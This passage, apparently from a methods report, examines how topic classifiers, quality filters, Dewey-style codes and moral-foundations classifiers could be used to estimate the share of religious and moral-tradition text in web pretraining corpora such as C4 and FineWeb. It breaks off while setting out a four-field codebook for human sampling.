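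The researchers ran this classifier on the 200 billion tokens left after cleaning and deduplicating 1.64 trillion tokens of Common Crawl text. They labeled each page with its most probable topic. Religion made up 4.8% of the corpus, or about 9.6 billion tokens, roughly as much as Literature (4.9%) and more than Science & Technology (4.1%).

WebOrganizer's figure is close to the 5% that The Washington Post found for "community" sites in C4. It is a better estimate of religious text because the Post counted whole sites rather than individual pages, and its category was not purely religious.

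### What the accuracy figures measure

Wettig and colleagues tested the classifier on pages outside its training data. It chose the same topic as the large model 93.5% of the time overall, and 87.1% of the time for its worst topic. They don't give a separate figure for Religion, but it must be at least 87.1%.

These percentages cover only the 86% of test pages for which the large model gave one topic a probability of at least 75%. On the full set, the classifier's agreement with the large model could be anywhere from 80%, if the two disagreed on all the other pages, to 94%, if they agreed on all of them. Many of the excluded pages probably mix topics, and they could easily include a bishop's letter about an election or a rabbi's column on marriage. The test may therefore be least informative about the religious pages that are hardest to classify.

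The small classifier is also scored against labels from another model. When the researchers reordered the topics and examples, the large model gave the same answer on 98% of the confident pages, so its labels there are consistent, but they could still be wrong. If it always filed Hindu astrology under Entertainment, the small classifier would be marked correct for doing the same.

Small error rates matter here, as they do for language labels. If the classifier wrongly labelled 1% of the other text as Religion, religion's measured share would rise by almost one percentage point. Correcting for such errors requires a sample of pages that people have checked.

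### How quality filters change religion's share

Researchers can also use the topic labels to see how a quality filter affects religious text. Wettig and colleagues applied two well-known filters to their 200 billion tokens and, for each filter, kept the 30 billion tokens that scored highest.

The FineWeb-Edu filter favours pages with educational value, using a small model trained to reproduce a large model's ratings of web pages. The DCLM-fasttext filter favours pages with short word sequences typical of a set of good examples, most of which are conversations with GPT-4. The table shows the effect of each filter on eight of the 24 topics.

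| Topic | Before filtering | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM-fasttext |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 4.8% | 8.1% | 5.7% |
| Science & Technology | 4.1% | 15.8% | 8.4% |
| Health | 6.5% | 14.3% | 7.6% |
| Politics | 7.9% | 8.5% | 12.4% |
| Literature | 4.9% | 5.9% | 7.7% |
| Social Life | 4.8% | 1.3% | 4.4% |
| Entertainment | 8.1% | 1.6% | 8.8% |
| Sports & Fitness | 7.3% | 1.5% | 3.8% |

These are shares of the researchers' own selections. The public FineWeb-Edu and DCLM datasets come from larger pools with different cut-offs, so religion's share of them may differ.

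Neither FineWeb-Edu nor DCLM-fasttext has a rule about religion, but both raised religion's share of the text by removing a larger fraction of other subjects, especially sport and, in FineWeb-Edu's case, entertainment. FineWeb-Edu kept 25% of the tokens labelled Religion and 14% of the rest, while DCLM-fasttext kept 18% and 15%. Hymns and religious legal rulings may still score badly with a filter that looks for chatbot-like text, but religious pages as a whole did slightly better than average.

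The fall in Social Life is just as important for an audit of moral traditions. This topic, which covers family, friends and relationships, started with the same share as Religion, but after FineWeb-Edu's filter, Religion had six times as much text. A lot of everyday moral advice is about how to treat parents, spouses and friends, so the filter probably removed much more of that advice than of theology.

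The filters also favour different kinds of writing. Across all topics, FineWeb-Edu raised the share of encyclopedia-style articles from 3.6% to 15.2% and of academic writing from 2.7% to 9.7%. It lowered the share of personal blogs from 22.9% to 16.2% and of transcripts of speech from 2.5% to 1.7%. DCLM-fasttext doubled the share of transcripts and almost tripled that of creative writing, but it cut the share of news and announcements by organisations from 3.4% to 0.6%.

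If the same holds within Religion, FineWeb-Edu would tend to keep an encyclopedia article on Islam and drop a transcribed sermon. DCLM-fasttext would be more likely to keep the sermon but would drop a mosque's announcements. The two filters could therefore keep similar amounts of religious text but differ in how much of it is outsiders' descriptions and how much is believers' own words. Wettig and colleagues have released the corpus with both sets of labels, so this can be checked by counting formats within the Religion topic.

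This change in subject matter helps explain why filtering improves models. The researchers trained models on randomly chosen pages, mixed so that each topic and format had the same share as after filtering. For FineWeb-Edu, this produced 84% of the filter's average improvement on nine benchmarks, so most of the benefit came from changing the balance of topics and formats rather than from picking better pages on each topic. For DCLM-fasttext, the figure was only 35%.

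A developer can also set the topic shares directly, as Olmo 3's developers did. Wettig and colleagues used a similar method, with 512 small models, to predict the best mix for two tests: MMLU, a set of exam questions on many academic subjects, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense. The predicted best mix had 3.7% religious text for MMLU, 4.9% for HellaSwag, and 3.2% for both together. The same crawl can therefore yield a training set with between 3.2% and 8.1% religious text, depending on technical choices made without religion in mind.

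### What the Religion label leaves out

The only note in WebOrganizer's definition of Religion is that the topic includes spirituality. Much of what people write about how to live falls under its definitions of other topics. Here is how WebOrganizer would probably classify some invented pages.

| Page | Likely topic | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An essay in defence of utilitarianism | Literature | Literature includes philosophy |
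| A campaign page against the death penalty | Politics | Politics includes social issues and activism |
| Confucian advice on caring for elderly parents | Social Life | Social Life includes family |
| A Buddhist breathing exercise for anxiety | Health | Health includes mental health |
| A guide to mortgages under Islamic law | Finance & Business | This topic includes personal finance |
| A detailed description of the temples of Kyoto | History | Detailed descriptions of tourist destinations go here |
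| A hymn to Krishna | Religion | Literary texts go by their content |

The 4.8% is therefore closest to the share of text whose main subject is religion. It can't be used to compare religious and secular morality, because philosophy falls under the Literature topic with linguistics and literary criticism, and the labels don't distinguish an essay on utilitarianism from a book review.

The labels also do not separate one religion from another. The 4.8% is an upper limit on how much of the text labelled Religion can be about any one tradition, but the limit is the same for Islam, Christianity and the Bahá'í Faith.

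Giving each page only one topic also distorts the count. If the classifier gave each of 1,000 church statements on abortion a 55% probability of being Politics and a 45% probability of being Religion, all 1,000 would count as Politics. An auditor could instead add up the probabilities, which would credit Religion with the equivalent of 450 pages. This would be fairer if the probabilities are reliable, but someone would have to test that first. Wettig and colleagues suggest allowing several labels per page as future work.

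### Library codes for 23.6 billion pages

Essential-Web uses a much finer scheme than WebOrganizer and allows two subject labels per page. *Essential-Web v1.0* (Hojel, Pust and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of 23.6 billion English documents, with 24 trillion tokens, from the American company Essential AI. The dataset draws on 101 Common Crawl snapshots from 2013 to 2024. Every document has labels in 12 categories, including its type, educational level and amount of reasoning.

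Essential-Web classifies subject matter with the Free Decimal Correspondence, a public-domain scheme meant to be compatible with the Dewey Decimal library system. Each digit of a code narrows the subject. For example, 5 is science, 51 is mathematics and 512 is algebra. Codes for philosophy and psychology begin with 1, and codes for religion begin with 2. A guide to Islamic mortgages could have one code for finance and a second for Islam, whereas WebOrganizer would give it only one topic.

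The labelling again relied on distillation. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model with 32 billion parameters, labelled about 105 million pages. The researchers then trained a model with half a billion parameters on a sample of these pages. This smaller model ran 50 times faster and labelled the full dataset.

Before labelling, they removed pages that failed general rules, some of which could affect religious text. One rule removes a page if its most common three-word phrase makes up more than 18% of the characters. In a litany with lines like "Saint Peter, pray for us", the phrase "pray for us" makes up nearly half. Another rule removes pages with fewer than 50 words, which would exclude many short prayers posted on their own. A third removes pages that a language detector does not rate as clearly English, so a Quran page that alternates between Arabic verses and English translation might be lost.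 This last rule exempts pages that look like mathematics or code, but not religious pages.

### How a Dewey-type scheme divides religion

Melvil Dewey published his system in 1876 for American libraries whose religious books were mostly about Christianity. The system's main divisions of religion still reflect that emphasis.

| Dewey codes | Subject |
|---|---|
| 170–179 | Ethics |
| 181 | Eastern philosophy |
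| 200–219 | Religion in general, philosophy of religion |
| 220–229 | The Bible |
| 230–289 | Christianity |
| 290–299 | Other religions |
| 294 (within the 290s) | Religions of Indian origin, including Hinduism, Buddhism and Sikhism |
| 296 (within the 290s) | Judaism |
| 297 (within the 290s) | Islam and the Bahá'í Faith |

The Bible and Christianity have 70 of the 100 three-digit codes for religion, and all other religions share ten. This does not in itself inflate the count of Christian pages, because dividing pages among more codes doesn't change their total. But the scheme limits what an auditor can find out about other religions.

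Three-digit Dewey codes separate Christian worship from church history, but not Buddhism (294.3) from Hinduism (294.5). Finer counts of religions may be possible, since some of Hojel and colleagues' filters use codes with a decimal, such as 005.1 for programming, but they report agreement scores only through the third digit.

The codes for the Bible also cover the Hebrew Bible, so an auditor who treated everything from 220 to 289 as Christian would count a synagogue's translation of Genesis as Christian text. Counting only 296 as Jewish would leave out Judaism's central scripture.

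Ethics is the hardest subject to classify when comparing moral traditions. Dewey puts Christian ethics in the religion class, at 241, and ethics in general, including utilitarianism, in the 170s. Confucian thought can go under Eastern philosophy, at 181. Three pages that each give advice on honesty could therefore fall under religion, ethics and Eastern philosophy if the first treats it as a Christian virtue, the second as a utilitarian one and the third as a Confucian one. An auditor who counted only the codes that begin with 2 would include Christian moral teaching but miss much of the Confucian teaching.

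### A sample query

Hojel and colleagues present the dataset as something that people can search with simple filters instead of training a new classifier for each subject. They built such filters for mathematics, code, medicine and science. A similar query for religions might look like this, with simplified column names:

```sql
SELECT
  CASE
    WHEN LEFT(code, 2) = '22' THEN 'Bible'
    WHEN LEFT(code, 2) BETWEEN '23' AND '28' THEN 'Christianity'
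    WHEN LEFT(code, 3) = '294' THEN 'Religions of Indian origin'
    WHEN LEFT(code, 3) = '296' THEN 'Judaism'
    WHEN LEFT(code, 3) = '297' THEN 'Islam and Baha''i'
    WHEN LEFT(code, 2) = '29' THEN 'Other religions'
    WHEN LEFT(code, 1) = '2' THEN 'Religion in general'
    WHEN LEFT(code, 2) = '17' THEN 'Ethics'
    WHEN LEFT(code, 3) = '181' THEN 'Eastern philosophy'
    ELSE 'Everything else'
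  END AS subject,
  COUNT(*) AS documents,
  SUM(LENGTH(text)) AS characters
FROM essential_web
GROUP BY subject;
```

The query checks the conditions from top to bottom and stops at the first that fits, so the narrow codes must come before the broad ones. It reports characters as a rough substitute for tokens. It uses only each page's main code, so a page mainly about law with Islam as its second subject would count as "Everything else". Also counting second codes would catch that page, but the shares could then add up to more than 100%.

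An auditor could also use the document-type label to count how many of the pages on Islam are encyclopedia articles, personal blogs or transcripts of speech. These counts would give a rough idea of who wrote the pages, though not of what the writers endorse.

The full dataset is very large, but Essential AI has also released a one-trillion-token sample, partitioned by two-digit code. Someone studying Christianity could download only partitions 22 to 28, but partition 29 combines Islam with Judaism, Buddhism and other religions, so someone studying Islam would have to separate out the relevant texts. An auditor would need to check that the sample keeps the proportions of the full dataset before using partition sizes to estimate shares of it.

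It would also be worth testing whether the codes find each religion equally well. Hojel and colleagues did such a test for mathematics. They listed 42 web addresses that lead almost entirely to mathematical pages, then measured recall:

recall = pages from the listed addresses with the right code ÷ all pages from the listed addresses.

The small model's recall was 97.6% for mathematics, but that figure doesn't measure its recall for religion. An auditor could list well-known Catholic, Sunni, Sikh and Buddhist sites and repeat the calculation for each tradition. If recall were 95% for Catholic pages and 70% for Sikh pages, the raw counts would overstate the ratio of Catholic to Sikh pages.

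### Agreement falls as the codes get finer

To judge the labels, Hojel and colleagues compared them with the answers of two other language models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 2,017 random pages. They measured agreement with a variant of Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches that would happen by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement).

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If two annotators agree on 90% of pages and would agree on 20% by chance, κ is (0.9 − 0.2) ÷ (1 − 0.2), or about 0.88. The table gives the small model's results for each level of code, with the groups an auditor could count at that level.

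| Digits used | κ | What an auditor could count |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.88 | Religion as a whole |
| Two | 0.81 | The Bible, Christianity, and all other religions together |
| Three | 0.63 | Islam, Judaism, and the religions of Indian origin |

An auditor can thus count Christianity with two digits, where agreement is fairly high, but needs the less reliable third digit to count Islam or Judaism. This difference comes from the scheme, not the pages, and would disappear if Islam had its own two-digit code.

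The 0.63 may understate how reliable the codes are for counting religious traditions. It is an average over every subject, and many of the disagreements may be over fine distinctions that would not affect a count of Christianity, such as whether a page is about Christian worship or Christian family life. Telling Islam from Judaism is probably easier than telling apart two neighbouring codes in sociology. But the test was too small to settle this. If about 5% of the random pages were religious, the test included only around 100 religious pages, with perhaps a handful on Islam. A second test set of 871 pages, chosen for science and technology, had none whose main code was religion.

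The scoring was also generous. Each annotator could give a page up to two codes, and the researchers counted a match if the two annotators shared at least one code. If one model labelled a page "Islam" and "law" and the other labelled it "law" and "politics", that counted as a match, even though only one of them had applied the "Islam" label.

Hojel and colleagues defend using language models as the standard by comparing them with people. Six people labelled 1,150 pages for subject, format, reasoning and educational level, three to each half. The average agreement between two people (κ) ranged from 0.38 to 0.54. Each person's labels agreed more with those of two leading language models than with those of the other people, and the two models' labels agreed most of all, with a κ of 0.81.

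This could mean that individual readers are inconsistent and the models are close to what careful readers would agree on after discussion. It could also mean that the models learned similar tendencies from similar training text. Both explanations predict the same scores. The second would be a serious problem for an audit of traditions, because models trained on much more text about Christianity than about Sikhism might agree with each other on Sikh pages and all be wrong. The comparison with people can't rule this out, since its scores combine four categories and are not broken down by religion.

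### Advertising categories and custom schemes

*CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-trillion-token English corpus from the Chinese company Meituan, with 26 broad themes and 105 narrower ones. The team adapted these from the categories of Google AdSense, a service that places adverts on websites. They used GPT-4o to label 500,000 pages, then trained a 300-million-parameter model on those labels. The scheme is finer than WebOrganizer's, but categories designed for advertising are unlikely to separate Sunni from Shia Islam, or Kantian from utilitarian ethics.

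Li and colleagues argue that filters like FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-fasttext narrow the range of a corpus, and they loosened several general rules. They lowered the usual minimum length from about 50 words to 25, so a page containing only a 40-word prayer would fail Essential-Web's rule but pass theirs. They also exempted pages on mathematics, science and code from these rules, because the rules wrongly removed pages full of formulas. Religious pages also have unusual features, such as refrains and verse numbers, but are not exempt.

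Li and colleagues also remove pages that closely match others in meaning, even when the wording differs, and this step could affect scripture more. Each match adds to a page's penalty, with 8 points for the closest kind, and a page with more than 10 points counts as redundant. Two English translations of a psalm use different words but mean nearly the same. If translations counted as the closest kind of match, a text with one other translation online would get 8 points and stay, while a text with two others would get 16 and count as redundant. The Bible has dozens of English translations, so this step might remove much more of it than of a Buddhist or Jain text that scholars have translated only once or twice.

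An auditor could also write a classification scheme designed to separate traditions. Wettig and colleagues' method works for any categories one can describe in words, and they propose using it to divide their topics further. The auditor could define each tradition in the same amount of detail, then have a large model label enough pages from the 9.6 billion tokens labelled Religion to train a small classifier. This would avoid putting most of the world's religions into ten codes, although the auditor would still have to decide which traditions get a category.

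Confucian family advice or utilitarian economics would be harder to find, because those pages are spread over the other 23 topics. A classifier might find every utilitarian page in those topics but also wrongly flag 1% of the rest. If one page in 1,000 were utilitarian, about ten of every eleven pages it flagged would be wrong.

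## Moral-foundations classifiers: scoring text for kinds of moral concern

Moral-foundations classifiers score text for kinds of moral concern, such as concern about suffering or about respect for authority, whatever the text is about. They might find more moral advice than topic classifiers, which sort pages by subject and so scatter that advice across headings such as family, health and politics. Researchers have mostly used moral-foundations classifiers on tweets, news and Reddit comments. An auditor could run one over a pretraining corpus to get a rough moral profile, but that profile would not show how much of the text comes from any tradition.

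### The theory and its critics

The categories come from moral foundations theory, which the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph set out in 2004. According to the theory, people everywhere share a few basic moral intuitions. Most text classifiers use five of these intuitions as their categories.

| Foundation | What it concerns | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Suffering and protection | "Nobody should go hungry in this town." |
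| Fairness | Equal treatment, reward and cheating | "He copied his essay and still won the prize." |
| Loyalty | Standing by one's group | "You don't walk out on your own team." |
| Authority | Respect for leaders, rules and order | "Listen to your grandfather." |
| Sanctity | Purity, sacredness and disgust | "Take off your shoes before you enter the shrine." |

Some researchers call the last one purity, and some add a sixth foundation, liberty.

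On his university homepage, Haidt describes the foundations as innate but says each culture builds its own virtues on them. Two traditions can therefore share a foundation and disagree about what it requires. A Hindu page against eating beef and a Muslim page against eating pork both express sanctity, so even a perfect classifier would give them the same label.

Much of the early evidence came from American politics. In *Liberals and conservatives rely on different sets of moral foundations* (2009), Graham, Haidt and Nosek report four studies in which liberals relied more on care and fairness than on the other three foundations, while conservatives used all five more equally. One study counted foundation-related words in sermons and found the same difference, so a sermon's profile depends on the congregation's politics as well as its religion.

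Some psychologists reject the idea of separate foundations and argue that moral judgements are largely based on perceived harm. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) describe this debate in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* and say the evidence favours a middle position, because studies often find several dimensions of moral concern, but these are correlated.

The main cross-cultural criticism is that psychologists developed the theory's original questionnaire largely with Western respondents, and that answers from other populations often did not fall neatly into the five groups. Atari and colleagues responded in 2023 with a revised questionnaire based on data from 25 populations. It splits fairness into equality, the concern that everyone gets the same, and proportionality, the concern that people get what they have earned.

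The revision makes the questionnaire better suited to international comparisons, but it does little to improve the text classifiers. Most of them still use the older five categories, even when their training data separates equality from proportionality. They would put a page arguing for equal inheritance in the same category as one arguing for paying hard workers more. A survey that works in 25 populations also does not show that a classifier trained on English tweets can recognise the same concerns in a Tamil hymn.

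### Counting words from a list

The oldest method needs no training. A researcher takes a list that assigns words to foundations, counts how many words in a text are on the list for each one, and divides by the text's length:

score(foundation) = words on that foundation's list ÷ all words in the text.

The original Moral Foundations Dictionary has nearly 600 words, and a second version has over 2,000. The extended Moral Foundations Dictionary has about 3,200 words and, unlike the other two, gives each word a weight between 0 and 1 for every foundation, so one word can count towards several. To score a text, the program adds up the weights and divides by the number of words it matched.

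Suppose a very short list has six sanctity words: "holy", "sacred", "sin", "church", "pure" and "desecrate". The table scores four invented sentences with it.

| Sentence | Source | Matches | Sanctity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep your marriage holy, because it is a sacred gift, and ask God to forgive your sin. | Sermon | 3 of 17 words | 18% |
| The museum bought a sacred statue from the church and two holy books from a dealer. | News report | 3 of 16 words | 19% |
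| Nothing is holy, no book is sacred, and sin is an invention of priests. | Atheist blog | 3 of 14 words | 21% |
| Do not let that meat pass your lips during the fast. | Sermon | 0 of 11 words | 0% |

The news report makes no moral claim and the atheist rejects the idea of holiness, but both score higher than the first sermon. The last sentence is a purity rule but scores zero because none of its words is on the list. The real lists are much longer, but the scoring works the same way. A high sanctity score for a web corpus might therefore mean only that it contains many religious words.

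The lists also overlap little. Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer*, found that the first two versions share only 281 words, under half of the first list and 14% of the second. Nearly 90% of the words in the extended list are in neither of the others.

Some entries reflect their compilers' assumptions. The second version assigns "father" to authority and "mother" to care, and Nguyen and colleagues found that Reddit posts mentioning fathers scored higher on authority with this list. Christians also call God and priests "Father", so the entry could raise the authority scores of many Christian pages, including pages about God's mercy.

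### Training a classifier on tweets and comments

A trained classifier can take context into account. Nguyen and colleagues built one called Mformer from RoBERTa, a small language model that other researchers had trained on general text. They trained five copies of it, one for each foundation, on human-labelled examples from three existing datasets. Each copy gives a text a score between 0 and 1.

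| | Tweets | News sentences | Reddit comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples | 34,987 | 34,262 | 17,886 |
| Average length in tokens | 19 | 28 | 42 |
| Labelled care | 40.6% | 24.8% | 26.5% |
| Labelled loyalty | 31.1% | 24.4% | 11.1% |
| Labelled sanctity | 22.3% | 19.9% | 9.8% |

The tweets cover seven topics in roughly equal numbers: Black Lives Matter, All Lives Matter, the Baltimore protests, the 2016 US presidential election, hate speech, Hurricane Sandy and #MeToo. The news sentences come from about 1,000 articles, most of them on politics. US politics accounts for 39% of the Reddit comments, French politics for 22%, and everyday moral life, such as relationship problems, for 39%. None of the three datasets was designed to sample scripture, sermons or religious rulings.

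The examples are also much shorter than web pages, averaging 27 tokens compared with about 430 for documents in C4. An auditor would probably have to cut each page into pieces and decide how to combine their scores. Counting a page as sanctity-related if any piece is flagged would make long pages look more concerned with sanctity than short ones. If the classifier wrongly flagged 10% of pieces, and its errors were independent, it would wrongly flag 81% of pages with 16 pieces. Averaging the scores avoids this, but a page with one strong moral passage would then get a low score.

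Preniqi, Ghinassi and colleagues (2024), in *MoralBERT*, trained a similar family of models on tweets, Reddit comments and 1,509 Facebook posts about vaccination. They wanted their models to work on unfamiliar platforms, so in one version they added a second classifier that predicted which platform each text came from. They trained the shared part of the model to make this prediction harder, which discourages it from using features peculiar to one platform. On a platform left out of training, this version did better than the ordinary one, but only about as well as GPT-4 with no special training.

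MoralBERT has separate labels for the virtue and the vice of each foundation, such as purity and degradation. The labels record which of these a text talks about, not what it endorses. A preacher who condemns degradation and a journalist who only reports his words both use language about the vice. The labels are also partly guesswork, since the people who labelled the Reddit comments had not separated virtues from vices, and Preniqi and colleagues used a program that scores positive and negative sentiment to do so. There were also few examples to learn from, with only 715 texts labelled purity across all three platforms.

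Nguyen and colleagues chose not to separate virtues from vices, partly because cultures differ over which is which, so Mformer scores only whether a foundation is relevant to a text. The news sentence with the highest sanctity score in their test set, 0.99, only reports a man's view that sexuality should follow "its God-given purpose". Mformer recognises sanctity better than a word list does because it uses context, but its score does not measure whether a text endorses the view it describes.

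The choice of tool can also change a study's findings. Nguyen and colleagues reanalysed a large set of posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. In posts about family and marriage, every foundation except fairness was prominent when they used the second word list, but only loyalty was when they used Mformer. The two tools also gave different profiles for most of the forum's 47 topics, so an auditor who ran both on a corpus should expect the results to differ.

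### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar text

Researchers often measure these classifiers by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a classifier gives a higher score to a random text with the foundation than to a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect classifier gets 1. Mformer's AUC was between 0.83 and 0.85 for each foundation on held-out examples from its three sources combined, but only 0.71 to 0.75 on the news sentences.

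An auditor needs to know how much accuracy falls on text unlike the training data. In *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models*, Skórski and Landowska (2025) trained DeBERTa, a newer small model, and compared its results on platforms included in its training data with its results on other platforms.

| Foundation | Tweets, familiar | Tweets, unfamiliar | Reddit, familiar | Reddit, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
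| Care | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Fairness | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Loyalty | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Authority | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Sanctity | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.80 |

The AUC fell by 0.06 to 0.15. Tweets and Reddit comments are fairly similar, since both are short, informal and often about politics. A medieval commentary or a ruling on Islamic finance differs much more from both, so the AUC could well fall further on such texts.

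Even on familiar text, the model is too inaccurate to give a reliable count. At one threshold that Skórski and Landowska report, it missed 13% of Reddit comments that expressed sanctity and wrongly flagged 29% of those that didn't. If those rates held for a corpus in which 5% of documents expressed sanctity, the model would flag 32% of all documents. If the true share doubled to 10%, it would flag 35%, only about three percentage points more.

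The third approach is to ask a large language model which foundations a text expresses. Skórski and Landowska found that prompted models did worse than DeBERTa and often missed sanctity and loyalty. Claude Sonnet 4 missed 65% of the tweets labelled sanctity. A prompt that put more emphasis on finding every foundation cut this to 42%, but false alarms rose from 9.5% to 22%.

*Beyond Human Judgment* (2025), a later study by the same researchers, reached a much more favourable conclusion. The first study counted a foundation as present if even one annotator had marked it, while the later one estimated how reliable each annotator was and gave the labels different weights. By this standard, prompted models usually ranked among the best quarter of annotators, and Claude Sonnet 4 missed only 8% of the tweets with sanctity, compared with 65% in the first study on the same dataset. The prompts also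 differed, but the size of the change shows how much the result depends on which labels researchers treat as correct.

The wording of the request also matters. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *MoVa*, gathered 16 datasets that cover four theories of morals and values, then compared two ways to prompt a model. Asking about all five foundations at once worked much better than asking about each one separately. On Reddit comments, it doubled the score for authority from 0.21 to 0.43 and raised the score for sanctity from 0.14 to 0.38. These are F1 scores, which combine the fraction of flagged texts that are correct (precision) with the fraction of true cases found (recall):

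F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

Adding definitions, examples or a request for reasoning brought no significant further gain. To find out why asking about all five foundations together helped, Chen and colleagues returned to separate questions but gave the model its earlier answers for the other four foundations. This brought most of the improvement. The model seems to use the tendency of foundations to appear together, which helps labelling but means that the five scores carry less independent information than five separate measurements would.

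The newest comparison is in *Less Is Moral* (Fu and Rizoiu, 2026), which introduces a classifier called CHARM. Fu and Rizoiu adapted a model with eight billion parameters and trained it on labelled text, passages that annotators had marked as the reason for a label, and signals about hate speech and cooperation. The table gives the AUC on nine datasets. CHARM was trained on text from the first four and Mformer on text from the first three, while MoVa's method needs no training.

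| Text | CHARM | MoVa | Mformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| Reddit comments | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| News sentences | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Tweets in four languages | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| Debate arguments | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Everyday rules of behaviour | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Moral rules behind chatbot answers | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Short scenarios by psychologists | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.81 |
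| Instagram comments in Portuguese | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.62 |

CHARM is better than Mformer on everything except tweets, and the difference is largest outside English. Mformer scores 0.62 on Portuguese comments, which is too close to guessing for an auditor to use it on a multilingual corpus. CHARM's scores of 0.77 and 0.73 on moral rules are less encouraging, because such rules resemble the advice that an auditor of moral traditions would most want to find.

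Fu and Rizoiu also used CHARM to study endorsement, which they define as retweeting. In tweets about COVID-19, authors' moral profiles predicted who would retweet them with an AUC of 0.84, compared with 0.72 for retweeters' profiles. This is useful for studying how misinformation spreads, but because it concerns readers' reactions, an auditor can't use it to determine whether a page endorses the moral views it mentions.

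### Nineteen values instead of five foundations

An auditor who finds five categories too coarse could use the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values. Its refined version has 19 values, including humility and two kinds of self-direction. In *Human Values in a Single Sentence*, Yeste and Rosso (2026) tested how well models detect these values in 74,000 sentences from news articles and political manifestos, some machine-translated into English.

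Their classifier was reasonably good at detecting whether a sentence expressed any value, with an F1 of about 0.73. Identifying the particular values was much harder, and the best system, which combined several models, had an average F1 of only 0.33 across the 19 values. This was partly because a standard classifier assigns a label only when its estimated probability is above 50%, which seldom happens for values that are rare in its training data. Lowering this threshold raised the average F1 from 0.28 to 0.32, which was most of the total improvement.

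This dataset's annotators also recorded whether each sentence presented a value as attained or constrained. Yeste and Rosso merged the two categories, as earlier researchers had done, so their classifier gives the same label to a sentence about a government that protects tradition and one about a government that suppresses it.

### No run over a pretraining corpus so far

No published study appears to report the results of running a moral-foundations classifier over a web-scale pretraining corpus. The closest work is by Yu and colleagues, who looked for moral foundations inside 14 language models. They split each model's internal activity into thousands of features and picked those most closely related to each foundation. To find out what a feature responds to, they ran 50,000 random documents from FineWeb through the model and examined the passages that activated the feature most strongly.

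Those passages help to explain the feature, but they are the most extreme cases out of 50,000, so they can't be used to estimate how common sanctity or loyalty is in FineWeb. Yu and colleagues found that models learn to separate the foundations during pretraining. The training text must therefore contain enough moral language for a model to learn the distinctions, but this doesn't give a useful lower limit on the amount.

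Computing power is probably not the main obstacle, because each of Mformer's five classifiers is about the size of the one that WebOrganizer's developers ran over 200 billion tokens. An auditor could score the same corpus before and after a quality filter to see, for example, if the filter removes more text about loyalty than about fairness. People would still have to check samples from both versions, because the filter might remove the informal writing that the classifiers handle best and so change their error rate.

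### Why a profile does not identify traditions

Suppose the classifier made no errors at all, and an auditor wanted to work back from a corpus's five average scores to the traditions in it. The natural approach is to treat the corpus as a mixture. Let *w*ₖ be the share of documents that belong to tradition *k*, and let *p*ₖ be that tradition's average score on a foundation. For each foundation,

corpus score = sum over traditions of *w*ₖ × *p*ₖ.

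With one foundation and two traditions, each tradition's share is easy to calculate. If tradition A has an average sanctity score of 0.6, tradition B has 0.2, and the corpus has 0.3, then A makes up 25% of the corpus. But if the corpus might also contain tradition C, with a score of 0.4, many mixes fit. It could be 25% A and 75% B, or 50% B and 50% C. More text would not help, since the corpus score would still be 0.3.

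Each foundation's score gives one equation, and the requirement that the shares add up to 100% gives another. Five scores therefore give six equations, which can determine the shares of at most six groups. One group has to be text that belongs to no tradition, such as patents and phone reviews, which leaves five traditions. If those are Christianity, Islam, Hinduism, Buddhism and Judaism, the method can't also measure Confucianism or utilitarianism, or separate Catholics from Protestants. The 19 Schwartz values would raise the limit to 20 groups, but their scores are far less accurate.

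Even six groups can be separated only if their profiles are clearly different. If two traditions had sanctity scores of 0.30 and 0.28, an error of 0.01 in the corpus score would move the estimated split between them by 50 percentage points. Scores on other foundations could help to separate them, unless those were also close, as they might well be for two branches of the same religion.

The least realistic condition is that the auditor must also know each tradition's profile in advance, and that the profile must be the same in every kind of writing. In Mformer's training data, annotators marked loyalty in 31% of tweets and 11% of Reddit comments, and a tradition's sermons, legal rulings and news sites could differ at least as much. In the example with two traditions, if A's true average in this corpus were 0.4 instead of 0.6 because more of its text was news, A's share would be 50%, twice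 the original estimate.

To measure the profiles properly, an auditor would need a large, varied set of texts from each tradition, with checked labels. The auditor could train a classifier on the same texts to recognise the traditions directly, without using the foundations.

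## Estimating shares from a sample read by people

An auditor can estimate a tradition's share without a classifier by having people read a random sample of documents and count those that qualify. People also have to read documents to find out how often a classifier is wrong. This takes fairly little reading for a large tradition but a great deal for a small one. In the hand audits of small-language corpora, people read at most 100 lines per corpus, which gives at most about a 5% chance of seeing even one line from a category that makes up 0.05% of lines.

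### The sampling frame

Suppose an auditor wants to estimate how much of C4 is about Sikhism. The numbers in this example are invented, except for C4's size. The auditor first needs a sampling frame, a list of everything that could be sampled. C4 is public, so the auditor can list its 365 million documents, pick some with a random-number generator, and publish the generator's starting value so others can draw the same sample.

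A random sample of documents lets the auditor estimate a tradition's share of documents. To estimate its share of tokens, the auditor could pick tokens at random and read the document that contains each one. A 40,000-token scripture would then be 40 times as likely to come up as a 1,000-token news report. Either estimate applies only to C4, not to a training mix drawn from it.

### A codebook with four fields

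Readers need a codebook, a set of written rules, so that they all answer the same questions. Four separate fields work better than a single label such as "Sikh", which would mix up what a page is about with who wrote it and what they think.

| Field | Question | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Tradition discussed | Which traditions is the page about? | Any number from a list, other, none |
| Author's standpoint | Which tradition does the author write from, going only by the page? | One from the list, none, not stated |
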